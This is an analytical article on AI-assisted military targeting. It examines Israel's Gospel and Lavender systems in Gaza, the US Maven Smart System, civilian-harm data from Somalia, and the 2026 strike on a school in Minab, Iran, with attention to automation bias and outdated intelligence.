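Officers did not always have a good idea of how many people were inside a building. They reportedly estimated the number with software that combined drone images with a count of phones connecting to nearby masts. This count could miss young children, who have no phones, and people whose batteries had run out while the power was off. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) found that four of the army's digital tools in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

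In June 2024 AP published an investigation of ten strikes that had killed many members of the same families. It found no obvious military target in any of them, but the strikes were not a random sample, and a militant asleep in a flat would not be obvious to a reporter. *Human Toll in Gaza* (Crawford, 2025) gives the Gaza health ministry's figure of 67,075 people killed by 3 October 2025, which may be a significant undercount. This figure does not show how many civilians died in strikes on targets selected with the Gospel, because it does not separate fighters from civilians and it includes people killed in other strikes.

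### Did it end the shortage of targets?

The Israeli air force ran out of valuable targets after three weeks of the 2014 war and ten days of the 2021 war, according to +972 Magazine's sources. The army created the Targeting Directorate in 2019 to solve this problem. Yossi Sariel, who later commanded Unit 8200, wrote a book in which he imagined having 80,000 targets ready before a war and adding 1,500 every day during it, according to Arab News' *How Israel's use of AI in Gaza has transformed warfare*. He wanted to remove what he called the "human bottleneck". The list ran low again in the 2023 war, and two unnamed people told The Washington Post that the Gospel quickly supplied hundreds more targets, which allowed the bombing to continue without a break.

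The army also found more targets by broadening its definition of a target. A security official told +972 Magazine that analysts in earlier operations had not regularly marked the homes of junior Hamas members for bombing. Half of the 2,687 targets struck in the first five days were what the army calls "power targets", which include residential towers and public buildings. One source said analysts had to look for high-rises where half a floor could be linked to Hamas. A former intelligence official said every building in Gaza had some connection to Hamas. If so, a program could identify these connections correctly every time without giving a reason to choose one building over another.

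The shortage of targets had therefore limited the bombing, although no rule required this limit. Analysts needed weeks to prepare a target, so the air force eventually had to stop or slow down. Once software and looser criteria ended the shortage, the amount of bombing depended much more on what commanders permitted.

### Reporting and research since 2024

Sylvia partly revised his view after the reports on Lavender. In RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, written nearly nine months into the war, he concluded that the army's use of AI had been "more about speed than accuracy". He added that nobody could fully check the reports without access to the army's systems. The army updated its account in October 2026 and still maintains that neither the Gospel nor Lavender selects targets.

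The army has continued to announce totals. In September 2025 a spokesman said it had targeted more than 2,000 "terror assets" in one phase of its offensive, according to JNS's *IAF hits over 140 terror targets in Strip* (2025).

In *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, Trabucco and Larsen (2025) studied the Gospel and Lavender to advise the Danish armed forces. They warn that the volume of data could overwhelm the people meant to supervise such systems, and they recommend telling commanders how a system was trained and tested and what its risks are. Israeli commanders who did not know which findings came from an algorithm could not have used this information.

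By the 2026 war with Iran, the Israeli army had connected far more of its forces to shared software. Colonel Rotem Bashi, who commands its data unit, said that headquarters, pilots, ships and soldiers in the field now all had "the same system with the same data", according to Ynet's *Seconds that save lives*. This should reduce failures like the one in Kabul, where the CIA's warning about children reached the operators too late, but it also means that if an analyst labels a building wrongly, everyone sees the error.

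## The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System is the American counterpart to these Israeli programs. It gathers intelligence from many sources on one map, marks possible targets, and lets an officer pick a weapon and order a strike from the same screen. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that every American combatant command (a headquarters that runs operations in a region or in a field such as space) had licences for it by early 2026.

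Much of the public information about the system comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who conducted hundreds of interviews for her 2026 book *Project Maven*. Reviewing the book in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus (2026) praises its neutrality but adds that readers may wonder whether Manson's sources sometimes gave her a curated view. This is hard to check because the budget is classified and the project has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years.

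### The project, the platform and Palantir

The Pentagon began Project Maven in April 2017, at first to find objects in drone video. The Maven Smart System is a software platform that grew out of the project. Google was an early partner but did not renew its contract after its employees protested in 2018. Palantir, a data company, then built the platform.

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Palantir as the main integrator, the company that connects and displays the data. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles maps and imagery for the military, was responsible for producing the computer-vision models, and several contractors helped to train them. Anthropic supplied the language model. Military staff check the labels, choose the targets and give the orders.

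This division of labour affects who is responsible when something goes wrong. If the software labels a bus as a missile launcher, the fault may lie in a model that Palantir did not make. If a report appears at the wrong place on the map, the fault may lie in the integration. If an officer strikes a correctly labelled lorry that turns out to belong to a fuel trader, the military has made the mistake.

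In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that the platform become a permanent programme in the Pentagon's budget, under its Chief Digital and AI Office. The platform reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates that the number has since reached about 80,000, but this is an extrapolation from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

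### From data feeds to a strike order

Central Command's version of the system drew on 179 data sources in 2024, including drone video, radar and intercepted signals, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. Before the system existed, analysts sometimes had to carry printouts between terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven until 2021, says they spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. The problem was real, but these figures are the recollection of the system's leading advocate and were not measured.

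However, the 179 feeds are not all independent. If three agencies receive the same tip from an informant and each enters it, the tip may appear on the map as three reports, even if it was only a guess.

Computer vision searches the images and draws a yellow box around each object it labels. People could not look through all of this material. Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery.

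The first version worked badly on video because it assessed each frame separately. If a camera records 30 frames a second and the model recognises a lorry in 80 percent of them, the label disappears in six frames every second and the screen flickers. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that analysts found this so distracting that they stopped using the software. The developers also had to choose whether to mark a person with an outlined box or a solid blob, which could hide a weapon on the person's shoulder.

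Once a user selects a target, the platform lists nearby aircraft and other weapons and compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. For example, one jet might be able to attack in six minutes but be short of fuel, while another has plenty of fuel but needs fourteen minutes. The program can rank these options far faster than a person working by telephone. The ranking assumes that somebody has already identified the target correctly, so it would be the same if the target were a lorry carrying vegetables.

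| Part of the system | What it does | Which of the six steps it serves | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data feeds | Bring in video, radar, intercepts and other reports | Observing | How reliable each source is |
| Computer vision | Labels people, vehicles and other objects | Observing | Whether the label is right |
| Shared map | Shows reports about the same place together | Linking | Whether the reports concern the same people or vehicles |
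| Language models | Search documents, summarise detections and suggest explanations | Linking and part of interpreting | Whether the explanation is true |
| Strike ranking | Compares the weapons that could hit a target | None; it comes after interpretation | Whether to attack at all |

The system gives less help with verification. A user can confirm or reject the software's label, but confirming that an object is a lorry does not show what it is carrying. To help users weigh harm, the map can display information about civilians in the area, but it cannot show a family that arrived an hour ago unless a sensor or informant has reported them. A commander still authorises the strike.

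When Manson studied the system in 2023 and 2024, its developers described six points in its decision cycle where people had previously acted. Computers had replaced them at three and reduced them to supervisors at one. Manson points out that Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which could mean little more than supervision, although military leaders often promise that there will always be a "human in the loop".

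### Language models

According to *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), computer vision, not the language models, finds targets in images. The language models speed up the work that follows. Palantir's tools let users ask questions about uploaded documents, set up assistants with access to military data, and build new functions without writing code.

Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models can also take in thousands of computer-vision detections and identify patterns over time, which would be pattern-of-life analysis. On the mountain track from the first section, the count stayed at about thirty vehicles a night when fleeing families replaced smugglers. A language model with access to linked journeys might detect that the vehicles had stopped coming back, which is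 the clue an analyst would need to recognize the change.

It might equally report that the "arms route" remained busy, because the earlier files called it that. Summaries tend to omit doubts, whether people or models write them. Language models also tend to agree with the user, so an officer who suspects that a building is a depot and asks about it may be told that it is. According to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the American military knows that models do this and that they invent facts, but does not yet have sufficient fixes.

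Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that commanders can use the combined system to generate lists of radar stations, missile batteries or command posts and rank them by strategic importance. After an attack, the system can review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Ranking places by importance requires much more interpretation than comparing jets by fuel. If the records still describe an abandoned headquarters as active, the error will push it towards the top of the list.

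It is unclear which language models the system uses today. Anthropic's Claude has powered these functions since Palantir brought it to classified networks in late 2024, but the Pentagon ordered its contractors to remove Claude after a dispute over permitted uses. Klare wrote in May 2026 that OpenAI was among the companies recruited to replace Anthropic. CSIS adds that SpaceX and Google have also agreed to supply classified networks, but it could not tell which of the three companies' models, if any, would run on the Maven Smart System. Claude is the last model that either source clearly places on the system. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has said that connecting new models to classified systems takes a lot of work.

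The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has also spoken of issuing intelligence products without human analysts. How much this matters depends on the product. An analyst would add little to an automatic count of ships in a harbour, and the next satellite pass can correct it. But identifying a building as a weapons store requires interpretation, and if no analyst has examined the product, the officer who receives it may be the first person to question it. The officer would also need to know that no analyst had been involved, which senior Israeli commanders, as noted earlier, often could not tell.

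### Twenty people and five thousand targets

The best-known claim about the system is that it let 20 people do targeting work that had taken 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The claim comes from a study of the 18th Airborne Corps, a US Army headquarters that began testing the system in 2020. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who work at the research centre that helped carry out the study, date the achievement to 2022, but CSIS attributes it to a series of exercises in 2023 and 2024.

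Soldiers in an exercise face no enemy trying to deceive them, and no civilians die if they are wrong. Communications and computers also improved in the nineteen years between the two teams, so Maven cannot account for the whole difference. A fair comparison would include the engineers who maintain the software and the people elsewhere who train its models. Even if the figure is right, it measures how many people a given amount of targeting required, not whether the targets were correct.

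The other popular figure is a rise from 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day once the system had language models. GZERO Media takes it from Manson. CSIS traces the underlying claim to one anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, who told Manson that language models made targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, which would make it 50 times as fast overall. The official worked for the agency that produced the computer-vision models and may have had good data, but nobody outside the agency can examine it. It is also unclear what counts as processing a target, which could range from confirming the label on a tank in seconds to preparing a full folder on a factory over weeks.

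The war in Iran gives some idea of the difference between processing targets and attacking them. American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, by the White House's count, more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. One of the places they struck was a school in Minab, although the White House called all the targets legitimate. At 5,000 a day, they would have finished in less than three days. The strikes neither confirm nor disprove the claimed capacity to process 5,000 targets a day, because a force can run out of aircraft, weapons or worthwhile targets long before its software reaches its limit, and staff may have prepared many of the first day's targets before the war.

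The capacity is useful only if people can check the output. If 20 people divided 5,000 targets among them over a 12-hour shift, they would have just under three minutes for each target. Nobody has proposed running Central Command with 20 people, but the two figures often appear together as evidence of progress. One army officer described to Manson how he approved the algorithm's suggestions: "Accept. Accept. Accept." He had been sceptical at first and could see little of the reasoning behind each suggestion.

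His speed may have been reasonable in some settings. After the invasion of 2022, the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to find Russian equipment for Ukraine to target. It sent Ukraine 70 possible targets on some days and 267 on the busiest day, calling them "points of interest" to avoid the impression that the United States was fighting Russia. A tank in a Russian column has an obvious purpose, much like a truck on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, so an officer who confirms the label has done most of the interpretation. With a pickup near a village, the officer also has to check what it is being used for, and after months of confirming tanks he may not slow down to do so.

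### How often the software is right

Project Maven sent its first algorithms to Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Manson says the team chose Somalia partly because a failure there would attract less criticism, and partly because someone on the project knew a commander. The special operators found the software useless and disconnected it. A contractor who had experience watching drone video later persuaded them to try again, and during a live raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in the bushes whom the human observers had missed. However, Kraus reports that the detections were wrong more than half the time.

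Manson's book also puts the detection accuracy of the first generation of models below 30 percent in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes below 10 percent. In a 2024 comparison, the software identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent. CSIS says the system has improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024 but gives no newer accuracy figure.

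These percentages are not enough to judge a system for choosing targets, because the public figures do not include the false alarm rate. Suppose drones film 1,000 vehicles, 10 of which are missile launchers. Software that recognises 60 percent of launchers will find 6. If it also mislabels 5 percent of the other 990 vehicles as launchers, it will wrongly flag about 50, and about nine in ten of the vehicles it flags will not be launchers. Halving the false alarm rate would remove about 25 of these mistakes, while raising the recognition rate from 60 to 84 percent would find only two or three more launchers. The false alarm rate therefore matters more to the people in the other vehicles.

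The models' accuracy also varies from place to place. In early 2022 they performed poorly with Ukraine's snow and tanks, so the team collected new satellite images and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight. The models improved, but their accuracy at detecting Russian armour is weak evidence of how well they would detect smugglers' lorries in a desert.

Supporters argue that good detection will save civilians. After the 2021 Kabul strike, which did not involve Maven, a project team member wrote that the ten victims would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. Software might have spotted a child in time to stop the strike, but it would not have corrected the analysts' belief that the driver was a bomber.

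### The car in Barisha

In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of their surveillance was focused on the compound. *Maven's dawn*, a study by Shabibi (2026) for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that Maven's software detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack.

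A man called Barakat later told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had finished work at an olive press and were driving home when helicopters hit them. He lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. His friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, died. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

The software correctly detected a vehicle. An accuracy test would count this as an impressive success, because people had missed it. If Barakat's account is true, the error came afterwards, when somebody decided that a vehicle near the raid was a threat. Better computer vision would not have changed that decision, though without the software the car might have driven past unnoticed.

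However, if the car had been carrying fighters to rescue al-Baghdadi, the same detection could have saved the soldiers' lives. The commander had to decide in the middle of a raid, and may have had information that the military has not released. The case shows that detecting more objects can lead to more deaths if there is no time to find out what they are doing.

### Strikes and deaths in Somalia

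Shabibi's study, published jointly with The Intercept in November 2026, compares Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in Somalia from the two years before and the two years after Maven arrived in December 2017. The figures below come from a summary of the study, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The deaths per strike are calculated from those figures.

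| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times as many |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times as many |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times as many |
| Share of strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | |

Most of the additional deaths came from the additional strikes. If the number of deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate accounts for the other 19. The rate rose because the share of strikes that harmed civilians grew from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5, while the number killed in each harmful strike hardly changed. With so few strikes, a gap of that size would appear roughly one time in four even if the underlying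 risk were the same.

The bigger problem is that the rules changed at almost the same time as the technology. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed the requirement for near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians (The Intercept, 2020). His administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. Either change could have increased both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike, even without the software.

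Comparing the two periods does not separate these causes. About nine months of the "before" period fell under the looser rules, and the operators had disconnected Maven for part of the "after" period. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so Shabibi could not compare those strikes with the rest. He acknowledges that other factors contributed.

Later events in Somalia suggest that the number of strikes depends heavily on policy. Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026) counts 48 American strikes there during Joe Biden's four years as president, when Maven was spreading through the armed forces, and 132 in 2025, after Trump returned to office. Africa Command's spokeswoman linked the increase to a directive of January 2025 that gave commanders more freedom to attack, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Quietly Oversees Record-Breaking 58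 Bombing Strikes In Somalia* (2026). American air support for a local offensive against Islamic State also contributed. Having the software does not force a government to strike more often, though it may help a government that wants more strikes find targets faster.

The death counts are uncertain too. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007, counting only incidents that Airwars considers fairly well reported or that the military has confirmed. The American military has confirmed only five civilian deaths in that time. The study's two minimums add up to 104 deaths in four years, more than Airwars' minimum for the whole period, so the study must have used a broader standard. A broader standard need not distort the comparison if the study used it both before and after.

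Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate in Somalia. That is a fair reading of the figures, but they do not show that Maven increased harm either, because the looser rules could have hidden a benefit. Palantir replied that its technology is "critical" to protecting civilians but gave no figures. Manson says the current system tags every piece of data, so the military could probably compare recent strikes made with and without Maven under the same rules.

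## The strike on a school in Minab, Iran

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, most of them children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, and the main American targeting database still listed it as an IRGC facility. Central Command had prepared the day's strikes with the Maven Smart System, so the strike on the school soon became a leading example in arguments about AI and targeting.

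The most detailed account comes from a Bloomberg report of September 2026. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* says that more than two dozen current and former American officials spoke to Bloomberg anonymously, including some who had worked on the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry. The officials said that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school compound. The Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), established only that at least one American missile hit the compound. The AP called the attack the deadliest reported strike of the war.

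### How many people died

Nobody has published a final death toll. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, most of them children, according to *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press report in Gulf News. But a CNN report carried by the television station KEYT says the same media reported 182 dead, including 168 children and 14 adults. State media may have revised their figure, or one of the news organisations may have misunderstood what the 168 referred to.

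American news reports in the spring gave similar totals. In March, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) put the toll at at least 165, and *Pentagon Report* (The Intercept, 2026) put it at 175 or more. In May, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) put it at about 180.

Later figures are lower. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission, citing Iranian officials, reported that more than 150 people had died, including around 120 schoolchildren. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) gives the mission's total as 157. Bloomberg, using its own research, counted 123 children, 45 fewer than the highest figure for children. No public source explains the difference.

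### How the base became a school

The dates in the table come from three analyses. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Amnesty International's dating of the wall. Other dates come from a *Washington Post* study of satellite images, carried by the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and the rest are from Bloomberg.

| Date | What happened at the site | Whose finding |
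|---|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | A wall went up between the school and the base | Amnesty International |
| Mid-2015 to early 2016 | The school got separate entrances | *The Washington Post* |
| By 2017 | An outdoor play area appeared on Google Earth | *The Washington Post* |
| 2018 | An image showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch, rows for assembly and play markings | Bloomberg |
| 2019 | American intelligence analysts noticed the changes and recorded them | Bloomberg |
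| 2022 | More walls separated a nearby medical clinic from the other buildings | *The Washington Post* |

The database entry had therefore once been right. The change at Minab took years and was visible in pictures that anyone could buy, unlike the change of traffic on the mountain track, which did not alter the nightly vehicle count.

None of these signs proves much alone, since military bases also have walls and football pitches. But together, a wall separating the building from the base, its own gates and children's markings on the ground are much harder to explain if the building is still a barracks.

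Accounts differ on what the analysts wrote in 2019. NDTV refers to remarks about modifications to the site, whereas the headline in The Decoder, a technology news site, refers to a note saying that the site was a school. If the note identified a school, someone had already interpreted the changes correctly, but the next reader would still have had to do so if it described only a new wall and gates.

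NDTV cites a June report in the *New York Times* that the officials choosing targets relied on a seven-year-old satellite image in which the school did not appear. Yet an image that old would date from about 2019, when the pitch and the painted walls were already there. The image may have been slightly older than reported, or too coarse to show such details. Or perhaps it did show the building, but the officials expected a naval base and did not recognise a school. Newer imagery would have solved the first two problems, but the officials might still have failed to recognise the school.

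### A note in the wrong system

The analysts recorded their remarks in a tool that was not connected to the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which planners use for targeting. The Defense Intelligence Agency oversees this ageing system and is also responsible for its delayed replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS). The Decoder reports that when Bloomberg asked about the flaws and the delay, a spokesperson did not address them directly and pointed to the thorough work of the agency's analysts.

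The warning about Minab was about seven years old when the strike took place, but it had not reached the planners. In Kabul, the CIA's warning about children did reach the drone operators, but too late, by minutes at most. Intelligence fusion is supposed to prevent such failures, but a system can combine only the records it can access. Maven's many data feeds could not have helped if none of them contained the analysts' note, or if nobody had matched the note to the target's entry.

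Errors accumulate in a database that nobody corrects, even if few sites change each year. If 1 percent of sites changed their function each year (a hypothetical rate), about 68 of every 1,000 entries would be wrong after seven years. A review that caught nine in ten of those errors would still leave about seven wrong targets on a list of 1,000. The real rate could be much lower for missile silos and higher for offices and barracks near towns, where civilians can easily take over a building.

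However, an entry with an old date can still be correct. An airfield that analysts last examined in 2019 is very probably still an airfield. Because analysts are scarce, it makes sense for them to give priority to buildings that change use easily and stand near homes. The school in Minab would have been a high priority.

Target vetting might also have caught the mistake, but it is optional, and a commander would have had little reason to request it for a site whose entry had classified it as an IRGC facility for years. The analysts who had noticed the changes had the best reason to request vetting, but they had no reliable way to reach the commander.

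### A thousand targets in a day

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Palantir-KI Maven*, a German account of the Bloomberg report, staff had only a few days for work that had previously taken weeks or months, and reassessed and cleared more than 1,000 possible targets in that time. Maven had cut much of the work of preparing proposed target lists from several hours to a few minutes.

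A computer can compile a list of targets quickly, but people need much longer to check whether each place still matches its records. If the reassessment took three days of round-the-clock work, a single team would have had a little over four minutes for each target, enough to read an entry and look at the attached picture. Ten teams working in parallel would have had about 43 minutes for each, in which an analyst could also order a recent image, search other systems and ask a colleague about a strange wall.

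Many people reviewed the site. The Berliner Zeitung lists intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, target planners, lawyers, commanders and the forces that fired the missiles. If six reviewers worked independently and each had an even chance of spotting the mistake, all six would miss it only once in 64 times. But if they all start from the same entry and the same old picture, they will tend to make the same mistake, so the later reviews add little protection.

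The officials Bloomberg interviewed also blamed cuts to the staff who work to protect civilians. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a strategy called Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the strategy called for deeper planning before attacks, including real-time maps of where civilians were. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, and Central Command's team reportedly shrank from ten people to one.

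Current and former officials told Allam that the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the previous year. Some of them may have been defending their own work, but the claim is plausible for Minab. Over three twelve-hour days, one person could have given each of 1,000 targets about two minutes, while ten people could have given each about 22. They could also have ignored radar stations in the desert and concentrated on buildings in towns. A larger team would still have needed the authority to take a target off the list, or at least to delay the strike.

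### What Maven did, and what staff thought it did

According to the Berliner Zeitung, the site's classification as an IRGC facility went into Maven along with details of other possible targets, and Maven's recommended targets for the first day included the site. The software therefore helped put the school on the list, but it was sorting places that the armed forces already regarded as targets, since people had entered the site in the database as a military facility years earlier.

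No public source establishes that software chose the school by itself, as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* states. The article adds that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that people decide what to attack and when. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led the same command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. His opinion does not establish how closely that person had examined the recommendation.

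Iran's representative told the UN Security Council on 24 November that the United States had used Maven and Anthropic's language model Claude to identify and prioritise targets and supply coordinates, according to Tehran Times' *The Silicon Valley kill chain* (2026). He based this on published reports about operations in general on the day of the strike, which do not show whether a language model handled the Minab entry or whether an ordinary ranking program moved it up the list.

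Within weeks of the strike, former officials blamed people rather than AI, Livingstone reports, citing the news site Semafor. People had failed to update the database and had approved the attack. But the officials Bloomberg later interviewed described a mistake that involved both people and AI. Some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven because they expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The Berliner Zeitung adds that it is unclear why they expected this.

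Automation bias usually means accepting something that a machine has produced. The staff at Central Command seem to have made the less obvious mistake of treating the lack of a warning from Maven as evidence that the intelligence was sound. If Maven had no function for detecting old intelligence, the lack of a warning about Minab was not evidence that the intelligence was current, and a planner who relied on it might reasonably have spent his four minutes on some other question.

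Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. This may well be true in the narrow sense that the software worked as designed, but it doesn't explain why military users believed it did more. Palantir may have oversold it, the military may have trained its staff badly, or the staff may have assumed that a system with so much data would flag an obvious contradiction. Only the first would be the company's fault, and the public evidence does not show which happened.

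Staff working without Maven would have found the same database entry, so they could have attacked the school too. They would probably have worked more slowly and might have had to leave some targets for later days, but the delay would have helped only if somebody had used it to look at the site again. Maven probably let a bad record pass through the process faster and made some of the people involved less careful about it.

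### The Pentagon's unreleased inquiry

Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the strike, according to Bloomberg's sources. The Intercept reported that by 11 March the military had preliminarily found that it carried out the attack, which contradicted President Trump's earlier claims. The military then opened a formal investigation.

CNN reported that Central Command received the investigation's findings in April. An official told the network that the later delay was for further examination, because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. In May Cooper told Congress that the inquiry was "coming to an end". In June ABC News reported that senators were trying to withhold the defence secretary's travel money until the Pentagon released the report (*Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases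 report*, 2026). In July Stewart and Ali reported another demand from lawmakers for publication (*Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026).

By October, officials were saying that the inquiry had been all but complete for several months. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, says that advisers to Pete Hegseth had told some staff the report would not come out before the elections. The Pentagon still said the investigation was continuing, and it had released nothing by early December.

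Congress is considering requiring the Pentagon to hand over the report. The House version of the bill sets the deadline at 30 days after the investigation is complete, so the Pentagon could postpone it by keeping the investigation formally open. The Senate's draft would also require the release of inquiries into other incidents that harmed civilians.

### What the United Nations mission concluded

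The UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran, a group of independent experts, published its findings on 17 September. It concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, so the damage did not come from a stray missile or an attack on the IRGC compound next door. The mission called the school a clearly identifiable civilian object and found no evidence of military use. In March, Hegseth alleged that Iran was using schools to launch attacks, but that general claim is not evidence that this school was used that way.

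Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, summarises the mission as saying that the United States "intentionally targeted a school building". The mission found that American forces aimed at the building, which does not mean that they knew it was a school and wanted to kill the pupils. It found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack.

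The UN mission also said that the United States had acted recklessly while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report. That is a more serious accusation than carelessness, but it does not require that anyone meant to hit the school. When Trump said in June that "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose, he was denying something that the mission did not allege.

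The White House called the Human Rights Council's work "unserious nonsense", and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. Neither response included another explanation for why the missiles hit the building. The mission's finding is provisional, because "reasonable grounds to believe" is a weaker standard than proof at a criminal trial. The mission's claim about what American officers knew is particularly hard for outsiders to check while the Pentagon's inquiry remains secret.

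The mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had not adequately verified it. This complicates the explanation based on old data, because accounts of Bloomberg's report mostly say the building was on the target list because of an outdated classification.

Both explanations could be true. A tip about a commander at the naval base would have seemed to fit the database entry, and somebody could have attached it to the wrong building. Something similar probably happened in Kabul, where analysts appear to have attached a genuine warning to the wrong house. A tip would make the failure worse, though, because the planners would have had a specific, recent reason to think about this building, and it would be harder to blame the length of the list for their not checking it again.

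The parties disagree about blame partly because they addressed different questions. The mission asked whether the attackers did enough to check what they were hitting, a duty discussed in a later section. Bloomberg's sources explained how the wrong classification survived, and Palantir spoke only about its own product. The program could have worked even if the database was neglected and the decision to attack was reckless.

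### Would watching the school have revealed the error?

Watching the site on an ordinary school day would almost certainly have shown that it was a school. Children would have arrived in the morning through their own gate, gathered in the yard, played outside and gone home some hours later. Few military buildings have that routine. An analyst would not have needed weeks of surveillance, as one might have in Kabul, where a single day of Zemari Ahmadi's movements could look like either a commute or a bomb plot.

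A satellite that passed over on a Friday, during a holiday or before classes began could have photographed an empty yard, but it would still have captured the pitch, the painted walls and the gates. At Minab, the buildings and grounds were better evidence that the site was a school than any single count of people, because they were there all week.

Watching every site on the list would have been impractical. As many as six Reaper drones watched one compound in Kabul, in a country where American aircraft flew freely. To watch 1,000 places in Iran for a day each, an air force would need 1,000 days of drone time over a country with air defences. But planners could have compared recent satellite images of all the sites with the old ones, and reserved close surveillance for the places where something had changed.

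Observation would have been less useful for checking the report about the commander. A school can be full of children on weekdays and still host a secret meeting at night, and drone footage might show only a few men going in. But even if the commander had been inside on 28 February, knowing about the pupils would have changed the decision about harm to civilians. The planners could have waited until the children had gone home, attacked him somewhere else or given up the strike. The label in the database hid these options because it gave the planners no reason to count children.

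### The checks added since

After the strike, Palantir added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for reasons to disqualify it and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed, a source told Bloomberg. Central Command has also tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Some Central Command staff had wrongly believed that Maven already had roughly these functions, and nobody has published test results for them.

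The age of the evidence is the simplest thing to check. A program without any artificial intelligence can compare an image's date with today's and, if the image is too old, block the target until somebody supplies a newer one. If the *New York Times* was right that the imagery was seven years old, this check would have at least delayed the Minab strike. It would not have helped if the person looking at the new image still identified the site as a naval base.

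Finding contradictions between records is harder. A language model could probably recognize that "play markings" and "IRGC facility" conflict, even though the two entries share no words, but only if it receives both. If the tool that held the 2019 note is still unconnected, the new check could read everything in MIDB and find the entry consistent. Connecting the two systems would have been more useful in this case than a better model.

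The Decoder reports that some targeting experts have suggested automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps. This would help wherever the map shows a school, and it would not depend on the military's own records. But public maps can also be incomplete or out of date, and an enemy could label a barracks as a clinic. The comparison is therefore too weak to clear or reject a target alone, and works best to prompt a person to look again.

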